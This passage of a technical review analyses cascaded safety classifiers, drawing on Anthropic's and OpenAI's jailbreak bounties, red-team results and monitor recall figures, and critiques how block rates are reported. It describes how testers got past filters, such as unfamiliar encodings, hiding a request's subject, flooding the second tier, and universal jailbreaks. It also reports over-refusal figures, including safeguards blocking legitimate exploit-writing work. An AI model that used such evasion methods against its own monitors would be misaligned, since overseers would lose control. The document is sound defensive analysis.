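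The true block rate is probably somewhat lower. Augey and colleagues found the real injections by running a language model over uploaded résumés and checking the results by hand. The test therefore leaves out any injection the language model missed, which makes both GPT-5-mini and the cascade look better. Augey and colleagues also set tier 1's threshold on the synthetic test set, so the 98.1% partly reflects that choice. The real résumés are better evidence because they were not used to set the threshold, though the sample has only 168 injections.

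Results for one class of injection, which used an encoding absent from the training data, show how tier 1 limits the whole cascade. GPT-5-mini alone caught 98% of these injections, but the cascade caught only 83%. Three other versions of tier 2 each caught every injection in the class when run alone. The cascade still caught 83% with each of them, because tier 1 had let the rest through without sending them to tier 2.

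A different tier 1 model might have done better on this class. Another small model the team fine-tuned caught 92% of these injections on its own at its default threshold. But at the threshold that gave 99% recall on the synthetic test set, it flagged 67% of the harmless real résumés, which would have eliminated most of the savings.

The two tiers also missed some of the same injections. Those that tier 1 missed at its default threshold were short and undisguised, and GPT-5-mini missed some of the shortest ones too.

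### Attacks unlike anything in tier 1's training data

*Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) tested what happens when tier 1 of a cascade encounters an entirely new family of attacks. The paper calls tier 2 the slow tier. The cascade classifies web requests, not chatbot prompts, so the percentages do not apply to jailbreaks or prompt injections.

They used seven families of attack on websites. For each family in turn, they trained tier 1 and set its thresholds without any examples of that family, then measured how much of it tier 1 escalated. They allowed each model to escalate about 5% of harmless traffic.

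One of the models was ModernBERT, a text encoder with 149 million parameters. When its training included path traversal, a family of attacks that try to reach files a website is not meant to share, it escalated 99.8% of those attacks. When the researchers left that family out of training, it escalated only 55.4% of the same requests. Across ten training runs, that figure ranged from 50% to 81%, although every run escalated at least 98.4% of attacks from the families used in training. Testing only on those families would therefore have missed both the weakness and the variation between runs.

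Many of these misses were confident, with ModernBERT giving 37% to 60% of the unfamiliar path traversal attacks a probability below 0.05. A cascade that escalates only cases near the middle of the scale would pass them. But ModernBERT still escalated about 98% of the attacks in two other large families when they were left out of its training.

Two general-purpose hosted models, Jev and Clef, did much better, each escalating at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family. They answer a yes-or-no question about a request with a probability, and the researchers did not train them on any attacks. But the attacks are public and may have been in the models' undisclosed training data, so this result doesn't show that the models can recognise wholly new attacks.

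Stricter limits on escalation widened the gap between ModernBERT and Jev. When tier 1 could escalate only 0.1% of harmless traffic, one run of ModernBERT escalated 6% of the unfamiliar path traversal attacks, while Jev escalated at least 82% of the attacks in every family.

Kisielewicz and colleagues tested three pairs of models, escalating a request whenever either model in a pair flagged it. To keep the total share of harmless traffic escalated at 5%, each model needed a stricter threshold than it would have had alone. No pair escalated significantly more of any unfamiliar attack family than its better model did alone. A fair test of any combination has to hold false alarms constant in this way, as Cunningham and colleagues also did when they compared their ensembles.

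Putting a lighter screen in front of a good classifier made the cascade miss more attacks. Jev alone escalated 99% of the unfamiliar path traversal attacks to the slow tier. When ModernBERT screened the traffic first and forwarded only the highest-scoring fifth to Jev, 79% of these attacks reached the slow tier. With a simple model that counts character sequences in ModernBERT's place, only 19% did. Hand-written rules were a better screen, and 97% of the attacks reached the slow tier. But on 423 attacks that exploit recently discovered vulnerabilities, the rules and Jev together escalated 73%, compared with 98% for Jev alone.

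Over-defence at tier 1 uses extra compute rather than causing refusals, but an attacker can exploit it to overload tier 2. Clef normally escalated about 4% of harmless requests, and 97% when the researchers altered them to look unusual. They calculate that if tier 2 can examine ten requests per second, the cascade can keep up with about 200 ordinary requests per second but only about ten altered ones. The escalation rate in the cost formula therefore depends on the requests as well as the classifier, and a developer needs a plan for when tier 2 is full.

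To catch attacks that tier 1 misses, Augey and colleagues recommend also sending tier 2 a random sample of the résumés that tier 1 passes. In the worked example, checking 1% of the passed requests would add about 0.2 units to the cost per request. Tier 1 passes only five attacks in every 100,000 requests, so the sample would reveal about one attack every 2.2 million requests. If tier 2 wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, someone would also have to sort through about 210 false alarms to find that attack. Sampling is more useful against a large wave of new attacks, because it would turn up many more examples that the developer could use to retrain tier 1.

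## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from two filters to a probe-led cascade

Anthropic's defence against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has used most of the designs described so far. In February 2025 it was two text classifiers that checked all traffic. By January 2026 it was a cascade with a probe as tier 1 and a text classifier as tier 2. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the successive versions, so there are figures for robustness as well as for compute and refusals. The robustness figures are much less certain.

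### The two filters of February 2025

Anthropic's constitution is a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It permits questions about making mustard, for example, but not about making mustard gas. A Claude model writes prompts and answers for every class of content on the list. According to Anthropic's summary, the team then translates these examples or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds harmless queries from a contractor to reduce false alarms. Each example comes with its label, so the classifiers are not trained to match a teacher model and are not distilled in the strict sense.

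Sharma and colleagues used such data to build two systems, each with one classifier for prompts and one for outputs. Some of their best-known results come from one system and some from the other.

About 183 active red-teamers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) attacking the first system, a prototype whose classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made the system answer all ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained such a jailbreak, even when Sharma and colleagues accepted answers with half the detail that a model without safety training would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have deployed it.

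The second system used smaller classifiers, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a narrower constitution that covered only chemical weapons. It cut successful synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to compute. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. The narrow subject probably helped keep refusals low. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the false positive rate on production traffic was about 1.74%.

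Anthropic also replayed a tenth of the red-teamers' prompts to see what each part of the defence contributed. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against the ordinary model. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without classifiers because the red-teamers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past them, so the answer no longer contained what the original question asked for.

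In the same month, Anthropic put a version covering chemical weapons online and invited the public to jailbreak it. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the challenge's eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The participants had an advantage over real attackers, because they received immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week.

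### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past the two filters, sometimes by eliciting answers that look harmless when read without the prompt. Such jailbreaks tend to make the model's answers worse, so an attacker who gets an answer may get a wrong one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 was right 74.2% of the time in normal use, but 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks. The gap between the two attacks still concerns Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

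Their remedy was the exchange classifier, which first scores the prompt alone. Once the model begins to answer, the classifier scores the output in batches of tokens, each time with the prompt and the answer so far as context. The software stores the computation for earlier text, so the classifier does not reprocess the whole conversation for every batch. The team needed no special training for this, because their existing input classifier, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, also worked well on exchanges. The extra 50% of compute came from using this model to read the outputs too, which a smaller model had done before.

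### From one classifier to a probe-led cascade

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front as tier 1 and replaced the larger one, now tier 2, with a version based on Claude Haiku 4.5. This cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from the new tier 2 classifier and a more efficient software pipeline, which together gave a threefold reduction without the cascade. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the tiers.

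The last system uses a linear probe as tier 1. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5, and the system averages the two logits with nearly equal weights:

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier).

The probe therefore has slightly more influence on the final decision than the much larger classifier. If the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2, the classifier has to give it about −2.4 to bring the combined logit down to zero.

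The table compares the four systems. "Two filters" is the team's own version of the 2025 design, and its compute is set at 100.

| System | Protected model | Relative compute | Production refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-tier cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe-led cascade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

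The probe-led cascade uses by far the least compute, about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. This figure is plausible because, after a threefold reduction from 150 units, the Haiku 4.5 classifier would use about 50 units on all traffic, and 5.5% of that is 2.75. Nearly all the cascade's compute therefore goes on the escalated exchanges.

The probe-led cascade, however, refuses more queries, about 500 in a million, compared with 360 for the two-tier cascade and 380 for the exchange classifier. The difference could come from the probe, which flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did in an earlier experiment, or from the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues measured the probe-led cascade's refusal rate during a month of shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores live traffic but does not act on it. Yet they describe the refusal rates in their comparison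 as coming from the first week after deployment. The protected models also differed, and users of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 may ask different questions.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of the 2025 system, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of all production queries that the system flagged. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% that the team measured for its own version of the two filters.

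The same page reports roughly 1% added compute, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. That comparison slightly overstates the reduction, because the 1% is based on the traffic of Claude Opus 4, which takes more compute to run than the model in the 2025 calculation, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage. But most of the reduction is real, since the probe-led cascade uses 3.5% of the compute of the two filters.

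### Counting serious vulnerabilities

Cunningham and colleagues measured robustness with a bounty programme for each system. Participants tried to get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to at least six of them, each scoring at least half what a model without safeguards would get. Because some campaigns were much larger than others, the team divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries.

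They report these rates without intervals, which matters because the counts are so small. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, the number found in a campaign follows a Poisson distribution. With λ as the expected number, the probability of finding exactly *k* is

*P*(*k*) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / *k*!

An exact 95% interval contains every λ that is reasonably compatible with the count. At its lower end, the probability of finding *k* or more is 2.5%, and at its upper end, the probability of finding *k* or fewer is 2.5%. For the single vulnerability in the probe-led cascade, the ends are the solutions of

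1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 and e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025,

which are λ = 0.025 and λ = 5.57. Dividing by 198,000 queries gives between 0.1 and 28.1 vulnerabilities per million. The other rows of the table use the same method.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
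| Two-tier cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Probe-led cascade | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

All four intervals overlap, but two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is a better test. Testers found 14 vulnerabilities in the two filters and the probe-led cascade together, and 22% of the queries in those two campaigns went to the probe-led cascade. If both systems were equally easy to break, each vulnerability would have had a 22% chance of being found in the cascade, and the probability of finding at most one there would be about 15%, which is too high to rule out chance. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.006 to 1.8, so the probe-led cascade could be far more robust than the two filters or nearly twice as vulnerable.

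The campaign was too small to show whether vulnerabilities had become rarer than with the two filters. At the two filters' rate, testers would find only 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average. Even if they had found none, the probability of that result by chance would have been about 4%.

The evidence that reading prompt and answer together helps is somewhat better. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries combined, less than half the rate of the two filters. If the underlying rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 4.5% of the time. This is only suggestive, because the grouping was chosen after the results were known and the three systems differ in other ways.

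These calculations understate the uncertainty because vulnerabilities are not independent. One skilled participant can find several, and Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 notes that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses. The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort, since a participant who sends hundreds of slight variations lowers the rate without making the system harder to break.

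Discovery times do not resolve the question either. The one vulnerability in the probe-led cascade took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues present as the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be shorter than a single discovery time, even if both systems are equally hard to break. The probe-led cascade also looks no better than the two-tier cascade, whose vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find. Participants estimated all these times themselves.

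### What changed between the bounties

The four campaigns also differed in ways that could have affected the rates. The protected model changed twice, from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think the first change made little difference because the classifiers provide most of the protection. The 2025 paper's results on replayed prompts support this, since safety training lowered the success rate by only two percentage points. Still, a newer model may refuse more attacks or follow complicated ones better.

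Before testing the two-tier cascade, the team replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones and their grading rubrics for practice. This probably made the participants more effective. The team also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paying more for universal jailbreaks and less for those that answered fewer questions, which may have led participants to put more effort into the attacks that count as high-risk. Both changes would have made the later systems look worse than under the old rules.

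Queries were also free in the later rounds, whereas participants in the earlier rounds had paid for them with credits from Anthropic. This change may have had the opposite effect, because free queries encourage people to send more of them, which lowers the number of vulnerabilities per query. The published figures are not enough to determine which effect was larger, so only compute, which does not depend on the testers, can be compared directly.

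### Universal jailbreaks inside and outside the bounty

Cunningham and colleagues report that no participant found a universal jailbreak for the probe-led cascade, meaning an attack that gets answers to all eight questions. Elsewhere in the paper they define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions. Every high-risk vulnerability meets that definition, including the one in the probe-led cascade. The result for the 2025 prototype also depends on the definition. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail, but none contained fully detailed answers to more than five.

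The early systems differ more clearly on the stricter definition. Four attacks on the two filters got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did, and it took 100 hours. But the exchange classifier faced a third as many queries, so at the rate seen with the two filters, testers would have found one or two such attacks.

The two-tier cascade shows that a bounty's failure to find a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists. No participant got answers to all eight questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's. An abstract on the paper's conference page accordingly presents this cascade as the production-grade system and reports protection against universal jailbreaks. However, Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using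 substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result for the probe-led cascade is the same kind of evidence, from a campaign about a third as large.

Government testers have had similar success. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that testers from the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security developed a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of only patching the fault.

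Automation may matter more than expertise. In October 2026, an update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compared an automated red-teaming system with the bounties the company ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The comparison covered eight questions and three generations of production classifiers, for 24 pairs in total. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

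The update gives neither the scores nor the number of queries, though Anthropic has promised a fuller account. It also compares the best result on each question separately, so it does not show that the system found a universal jailbreak. An outsider who built such a tool would have to avoid being banned while running it, which Anthropic's team did not have to do. Even so, the result suggests that discovery rates from human bounties underestimate what a well-equipped attacker could find. It applies to classifiers at least as recent as those in Anthropic's products during the spring and summer of 2026.

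### The classifiers in production

Anthropic first deployed the classifiers in May 2025. Its safeguards report from that month lists accompanying measures, including a standing bounty, contractors who watch black markets for jailbreaks, and planned responses to new jailbreaks. By February 2026 the bounty paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and had averaged more than 100 active participants a month.

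The Risk Report says Anthropic had not learned of any public universal jailbreak since the launch. It had learned of private ones through the bounty and outside testers, and had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. Anthropic treats public jailbreaks as the main danger because a novice could most easily get months of help from a method that anyone can look up. On that view, a classifier is useful even if experts can break it, as long as they report the flaws they find and the company fixes them quickly. The argument is weaker against people who find a jailbreak and keep it to themselves. Anthropic searched private forums and found none, but it concedes that it may not have reached the places where people trade them.

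Anthropic has also changed the classifiers repeatedly since May 2025 to make them more robust and reduce compute, and it generally runs a dedicated bounty before a significant change. The rates in the table therefore apply to particular versions, and the current version may be better or worse.

Some traffic does not pass through the classifiers. Anthropic exempts vetted customers who need answers that the classifiers would block, including up to 10,000 exemptions for one large life sciences company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports a much larger gap, which Anthropic later disclosed. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted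 the contractors, and the gap does not mean that any contractor sought help with a weapon. But a production refusal rate of 0.05% covers only the traffic that the classifiers score, and red-teaming the classifiers could not have revealed that they were switched off elsewhere.

In 2026 Anthropic extended the approach to cyberattacks. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, when a classifier detects cyber use, Fable 5 passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it. Users whose requests are wrongly flagged therefore still get an answer, though a weaker one, which should let Anthropic set a lower threshold than if it refused every flagged request. Anthropic calls the classifiers effective because Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of cyber skill, whereas Mythos 5 without these safeguards scores far higher. Those tests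 measure whether the classifiers recognise cyber tasks, which is easier than recognising tasks an attacker has disguised.

When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it published a list of the cyber uses that the classifiers are and are not designed to stop, and a draft framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks. A graded scale would suit the bounty results better than a count of vulnerabilities, because a count treats an attack that gets answers to six questions in half the detail the same as one that gets full answers to all eight.

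## Topic filters and reasoning monitors at OpenAI

OpenAI also uses a cascade against requests for help with biological weapons. According to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), tier 1 is a fast classifier that flags any content about biology, whether or not it is an attack. Flagged content goes to tier 2, a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers). Tier 2 compares the content with a written taxonomy of biological threats and determines whether the user may see it.

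The taxonomy separates help with weapons, which has almost no legitimate use, from dual-use biology, which serves both medicine and weapons. Within dual-use biology, it classes general scientific explanations as low-risk and practical help with producing or modifying a dangerous agent as high-risk. Tier 2 has to identify the weapons content and the high-risk dual-use content. The cascade runs on all of ChatGPT agent's traffic and checks the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

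### Screening by topic

A student asking how vaccines work and a person asking for help with a weapon both get the same result from tier 1. The escalation rate therefore depends on how much of the traffic concerns biology, however harmless it is. If π is that share, *r* the topic classifier's recall and *P* its precision, the escalation rate is

*e* = π*r* / *P*.

OpenAI reports a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%, so the escalation rate *e* is about 1.3π, where π is the share of traffic that concerns biology. OpenAI does not report π. If it were 2%, tier 1 would escalate 2.6% of traffic, and about a quarter of that would not concern biology. Better precision could lower the escalation rate to roughly 2%, but any lower rate would mean missing some biology traffic.

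A tier 1 that screens for attacks has no such floor on its escalation rate. Attacks are rare, so the better it recognises them, the less it needs to escalate. In practice it may still escalate more than a filter for a narrow topic, as Anthropic's probe did when it escalated 5.5% of traffic. Topic screening takes more compute when the topic is broad. Cybersecurity overlaps with ordinary programming, so a filter for it would probably escalate much of a coding assistant's traffic.

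The main advantage of a topic filter is that it does not have to recognise the jailbreak technique. Most jailbreaks change how a request is presented but not its subject, because the attacker still wants an answer on that subject. A classifier trained on known attacks can fail on a new kind. ModernBERT, for example, was trained without path traversal attacks and let nearly half of them through. A topic filter for biology can still catch a new kind of jailbreak because the request is still about biology. To get past the filter, an attacker has to hide the subject in both the prompt and the answer.

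OpenAI measured its classifier's 96% recall on prompts and answers resembling production traffic, where few people conceal what they are asking about. The figure therefore does not measure how well the classifier handles requests that hide their subject. Most of what the classifier misses may be passing mentions of biology, in which case its recall on dangerous requests would be higher than 96%.

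Topic screening also works only for harms tied to a particular subject. An injected instruction can be about anything, so ChatGPT agent has separate monitors for prompt injections. OpenAI gives no block rates for these monitors, and the injection results in the system card are for the model without them.

In its descriptions of these safeguards, OpenAI does not call the tier 1 classifier distilled or give its size or training data. The test labels were synthetic, so a language model probably produced them. If a larger model also labelled the training data, the classifier would be distilled in the strict sense, but OpenAI does not say that one did.

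### The figures from 2025

OpenAI's best-known figure predates ChatGPT agent and covers a reasoning monitor alone. It comes from the system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models released in April 2025. In about a thousand hours of red-teaming, red-teamers flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI simulated the monitor's decisions on these conversations and found that it would have missed four, a recall of 98.7%. The exact 95% confidence interval is 96.7% to 99.6%, assuming that the conversations are independent.

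The simulation could not show what the red-teamers would have done after being blocked. OpenAI acknowledges that attackers can try new strategies and says it relies on additional human monitoring to handle them. It also gives no false positive rate for the monitor, which matters because a monitor that blocked every conversation about biology would have had 100% recall on this test.

For ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI tested the two tiers separately, on different data:

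| | Topic classifier (tier 1) | Reasoning monitor (tier 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Content to find | Anything about biology | Weapons or high-risk dual-use content among biology conversations |
| Test data | Prompts and answers resembling production traffic | Difficult cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier monitor had missed |
| Labels | Synthetic | Written by biology experts |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
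| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

Tier 1's recall depends partly on its threshold, which OpenAI set to catch at least 95% of biology content. The card also lists a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both tiers. OpenAI does not define the term, but it presumably means how often the software runs without failing, since neither tier is nearly that accurate.

OpenAI built part of the new test from the earlier monitor's failures, so the drop from 98.7% to 83.8% does not mean that the monitor got worse. The earlier monitor would have caught none of the jailbreaks in that part. The 64.7% precision also applies only to this test. In live traffic, ordinary biology questions would be easier to clear than the test's borderline cases, but dangerous requests would be much rarer, so precision could be higher or lower.

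The August 2025 system card for GPT-5 gives the same figures for both tiers. OpenAI says it reused the models from ChatGPT agent without retesting them, so the card adds no new evidence about either tier.

### Limits on the recall of the whole cascade

The product of the two recalls, 80.4%, is not the cascade's block rate, because one recall was measured on all kinds of biology content and the other on dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test.

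Suppose, for the moment, that both recalls applied to the same set of dangerous messages. Tier 1 would miss 4% of them and tier 2 would miss 16.2%. If the two tiers missed entirely different messages, 20.2% would get through. If tier 2 would also have missed everything that tier 1 missed, only 16.2% would. With *r*₁ and *r*₂ as the recalls and *R* as the recall of the cascade, the limits are

*r*₁ + *r*₂ − 1 ≤ *R* ≤ min(*r*₁, *r*₂),

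or 79.8% to 83.8%.

The range is this narrow only if tier 1 also finds 96% of the difficult cases, and OpenAI has not published tier 1's rate on those cases. If tier 1 found 80%, the limits would be 63.8% and 80%. The upper limit of 83.8% is more certain, because tier 1 cannot add to what tier 2 catches, but it applies only to a single check on the difficult test set. Tier 2 probably catches more of the plainly dangerous requests. The cascade also makes several checks in each turn, so it may block an answer after letting the question through.

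### Attacks on the complete system

Red-teaming tests the model and the monitors together, though the results are harder to express as a rate. On the security company Gray Swan's platform, participants made 28,367 attempts to get dangerous biological answers from GPT-5 and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, equal to 0.98% of attempts. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups and reviewed ten from each. Its monitor would have blocked 58 of these 60, and OpenAI attributes the other two to grading errors. The 0.98% figure therefore overstates how often attacks would have succeeded against the complete system.

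Even so, with no real misses among 58 jailbreaks, the true miss rate could be as high as about 6%. The sample also weighted each group of jailbreaks equally, regardless of how common the group was.

The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to the monitors' design, the content policy and the monitors' written reasoning, found one jailbreak that got past every layer. It also found several that worked on GPT-5 itself but that the monitor flagged. While testing o3 with an earlier version of the safeguards, the institute had found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says it patched all seven. The research organisation FAR.AI found only partial vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent in 40 hours, but warned that the defence relied so heavily on monitoring that monitoring could be a single point of failure.

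### The safeguards of 2026

OpenAI added activation probes, which it calls activation classifiers, with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI reports that the model's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. This figure compares amounts of blocked activity, not block rates. The amount could rise because the safeguards catch a larger share of attacks or stop more legitimate work, or because users attempt more attacks. OpenAI says the safeguards can inconvenience harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

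OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), tier 1 now combines activation-based topic classifiers with an updated version of the older topic classifier. This tier covers cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry, and escalates content if any classifier flags it. Tier 2 is a reasoning model trained specially for safety decisions.

In higher-risk uses, probes also monitor for signs that Astra is about to produce something harmful. When they detect any, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then resumes or blocks it. If the second check correctly clears the content, a false alarm causes only a short delay.

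OpenAI also evaluates Astra's cascade as a whole, whereas the 2025 cards had results only for individual tiers. The test combines borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from production, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples. Experts checked the cases. OpenAI describes the reasoning monitor's performance as comparable to that of GPT-5.5. The results depend heavily on which cases OpenAI chose, so they do not estimate the share of dangerous requests stopped in live traffic.

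The clearest outside figures for biology come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which tested Astra with its safeguards on its own set of requests, BioTIER:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to refuse that the system refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests that the system allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

These results are for the whole system and count both full blocks and replies that a panel of models judged did not really answer the question. Astra refused more of the requests SecureBio wanted refused, but the share of harmless requests it refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. Astra still answered 17.1% of the requests SecureBio wanted refused, but not all of these answers were dangerous, since SecureBio had noted in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol that such answers vary in risk.

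Much of the improvement may come from the model itself. Without any monitors, Astra refused 97.3% of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacking models had written the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so the gap exaggerates the difference in ordinary use, but the two models still differed greatly without monitors. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, hoping that the two will make different mistakes.

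For cybersecurity, OpenAI reports the outcomes of attacks on the complete system. Known jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no successful attacks on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that involve exploiting real software flaws. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and it added defences against them. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though they could see which stage of the defence had blocked their attacks. To meet the criteria, a jailbreak had to get around the policy and leave the model able to do the work, so weaker jailbreaks would not count. The card does not give the number of attempts the four organisations made, so a block rate cannot be calculated from their result.

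### After a flag

OpenAI tells users in its help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that an extra check can delay the answer to a flagged request, and that the product may withhold the answer if the check fails. A notice about a check does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation of its rules.

Repeated flags can lead to a review of the account. Automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, look for ChatGPT agent users who are trying to make a weapon. OpenAI can ban these users, tries to stop them from returning under other accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases. For Astra, there are more steps between a blocked answer and a ban. OpenAI may monitor an account more closely, make the model refuse a wider range of requests, or remove access to its most advanced biological or cyber capabilities.

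Developers who build on OpenAI's models complicate this, because one developer's account may serve thousands of people. Since GPT-5, developers have been able to tag each request with an identifier for the end user. OpenAI can then hold back answers to a flagged user until the monitor has checked them, or ban that user without cutting off the developer's other users.

OpenAI expects that making a biological weapon would require weeks or months of questions, so a monitor that misses some dangerous messages can still flag the sender's account for review. OpenAI says that developing the UK institute's jailbreak, which got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards, would in practice have set off many flags and eventually led to a ban. This protection is weaker against someone who gets a finished jailbreak from another person, because the failed attempts that would have raised flags took place on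 a different account.

The only published test of enforcement is small. OpenAI sent two days of red-teaming traffic on ChatGPT agent through the review process. Every red-teamer active in those two days reached the human review queue, and the reviewers banned all of them. But red-teamers who attack a system all day are easier to notice than someone who asks a few careful questions a week.

Legitimate researchers also trigger flags, so OpenAI gives some vetted users wider access. Approved life sciences organisations can get detailed answers on dual-use biology, although the monitors still block help with weapons. Security researchers can apply for a similar programme, whose Daybreak Blue access level allows more defensive work. In OpenAI's tests on writing proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate a software flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under standard safeguards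 and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders use these programs to decide which flaws to fix first, so the standard safeguards also block much legitimate work.

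## What a reported block rate leaves out

Any block rate depends on the test. OpenAI's reasoning monitors had a recall of 98.7% on one test and 83.8% on a harder one. The rate also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets, what the developer counts as one attack and what counts as a success.

### Test prompts that resemble the training data

Hasan, Rahman and colleagues (2025) report in *Sentra-Guard* that their system missed one of 24,145 attack prompts, a block rate of 99.996%. The system translates each prompt into English and scores it in three ways. A fine-tuned text encoder estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful. A search finds the most similar prompts in an index of known attacks and harmless prompts. A general language model with no training on attacks judges whether the text expresses harmful intent. The system combines the three scores and sends doubtful cases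 to a person. The encoder is compact but not distilled, because it learned from the datasets' own labels.

With so many prompts, chance is not the main problem. If the prompts were independent, the exact 95% interval for the miss rate would run from 0.0001% to 0.023%. But that interval applies only to new prompts from the same source, and only if the system had not already learned from the test prompts.

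The published numbers make that assumption doubtful. Hasan and colleagues say they set aside 15% of their data for testing. They call their main dataset HarmBench-28K, and 15% of 28,000 is only 4,200. They also mention more than 56,000 training samples from two collections. If those were the 70% of their data they used for training, the test set would contain about 12,000 prompts, only half the number of attacks they report. The test also included harmless prompts, roughly 23,000 of them judging by the seven false alarms and the 0.03% false positive rate. Most likely, many of the test prompts were also in the training data, although the team may have used more data than the paper describes.

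Prompts can also overlap without being identical. According to *JailBound* (2026), the published HarmBench has 510 items, so HarmBench-28K must be a different collection or a greatly expanded one. Expanding a small set usually means putting the same requests into many different wrappers, and the number of wrappers is limited too. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) filtered two public collections of jailbreaks, removed near-copies, and had only 257 templates left. Hasan and colleagues removed duplicates, but that can still leave one version of an attack in the index and another in the test, where the search will easily match them.

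Even the count of one missed attack is uncertain. The paper reports a precision of 100% and a recall of 99.97%, but one miss and seven false alarms would give the reverse. The system may therefore have missed seven attacks and raised one false alarm.

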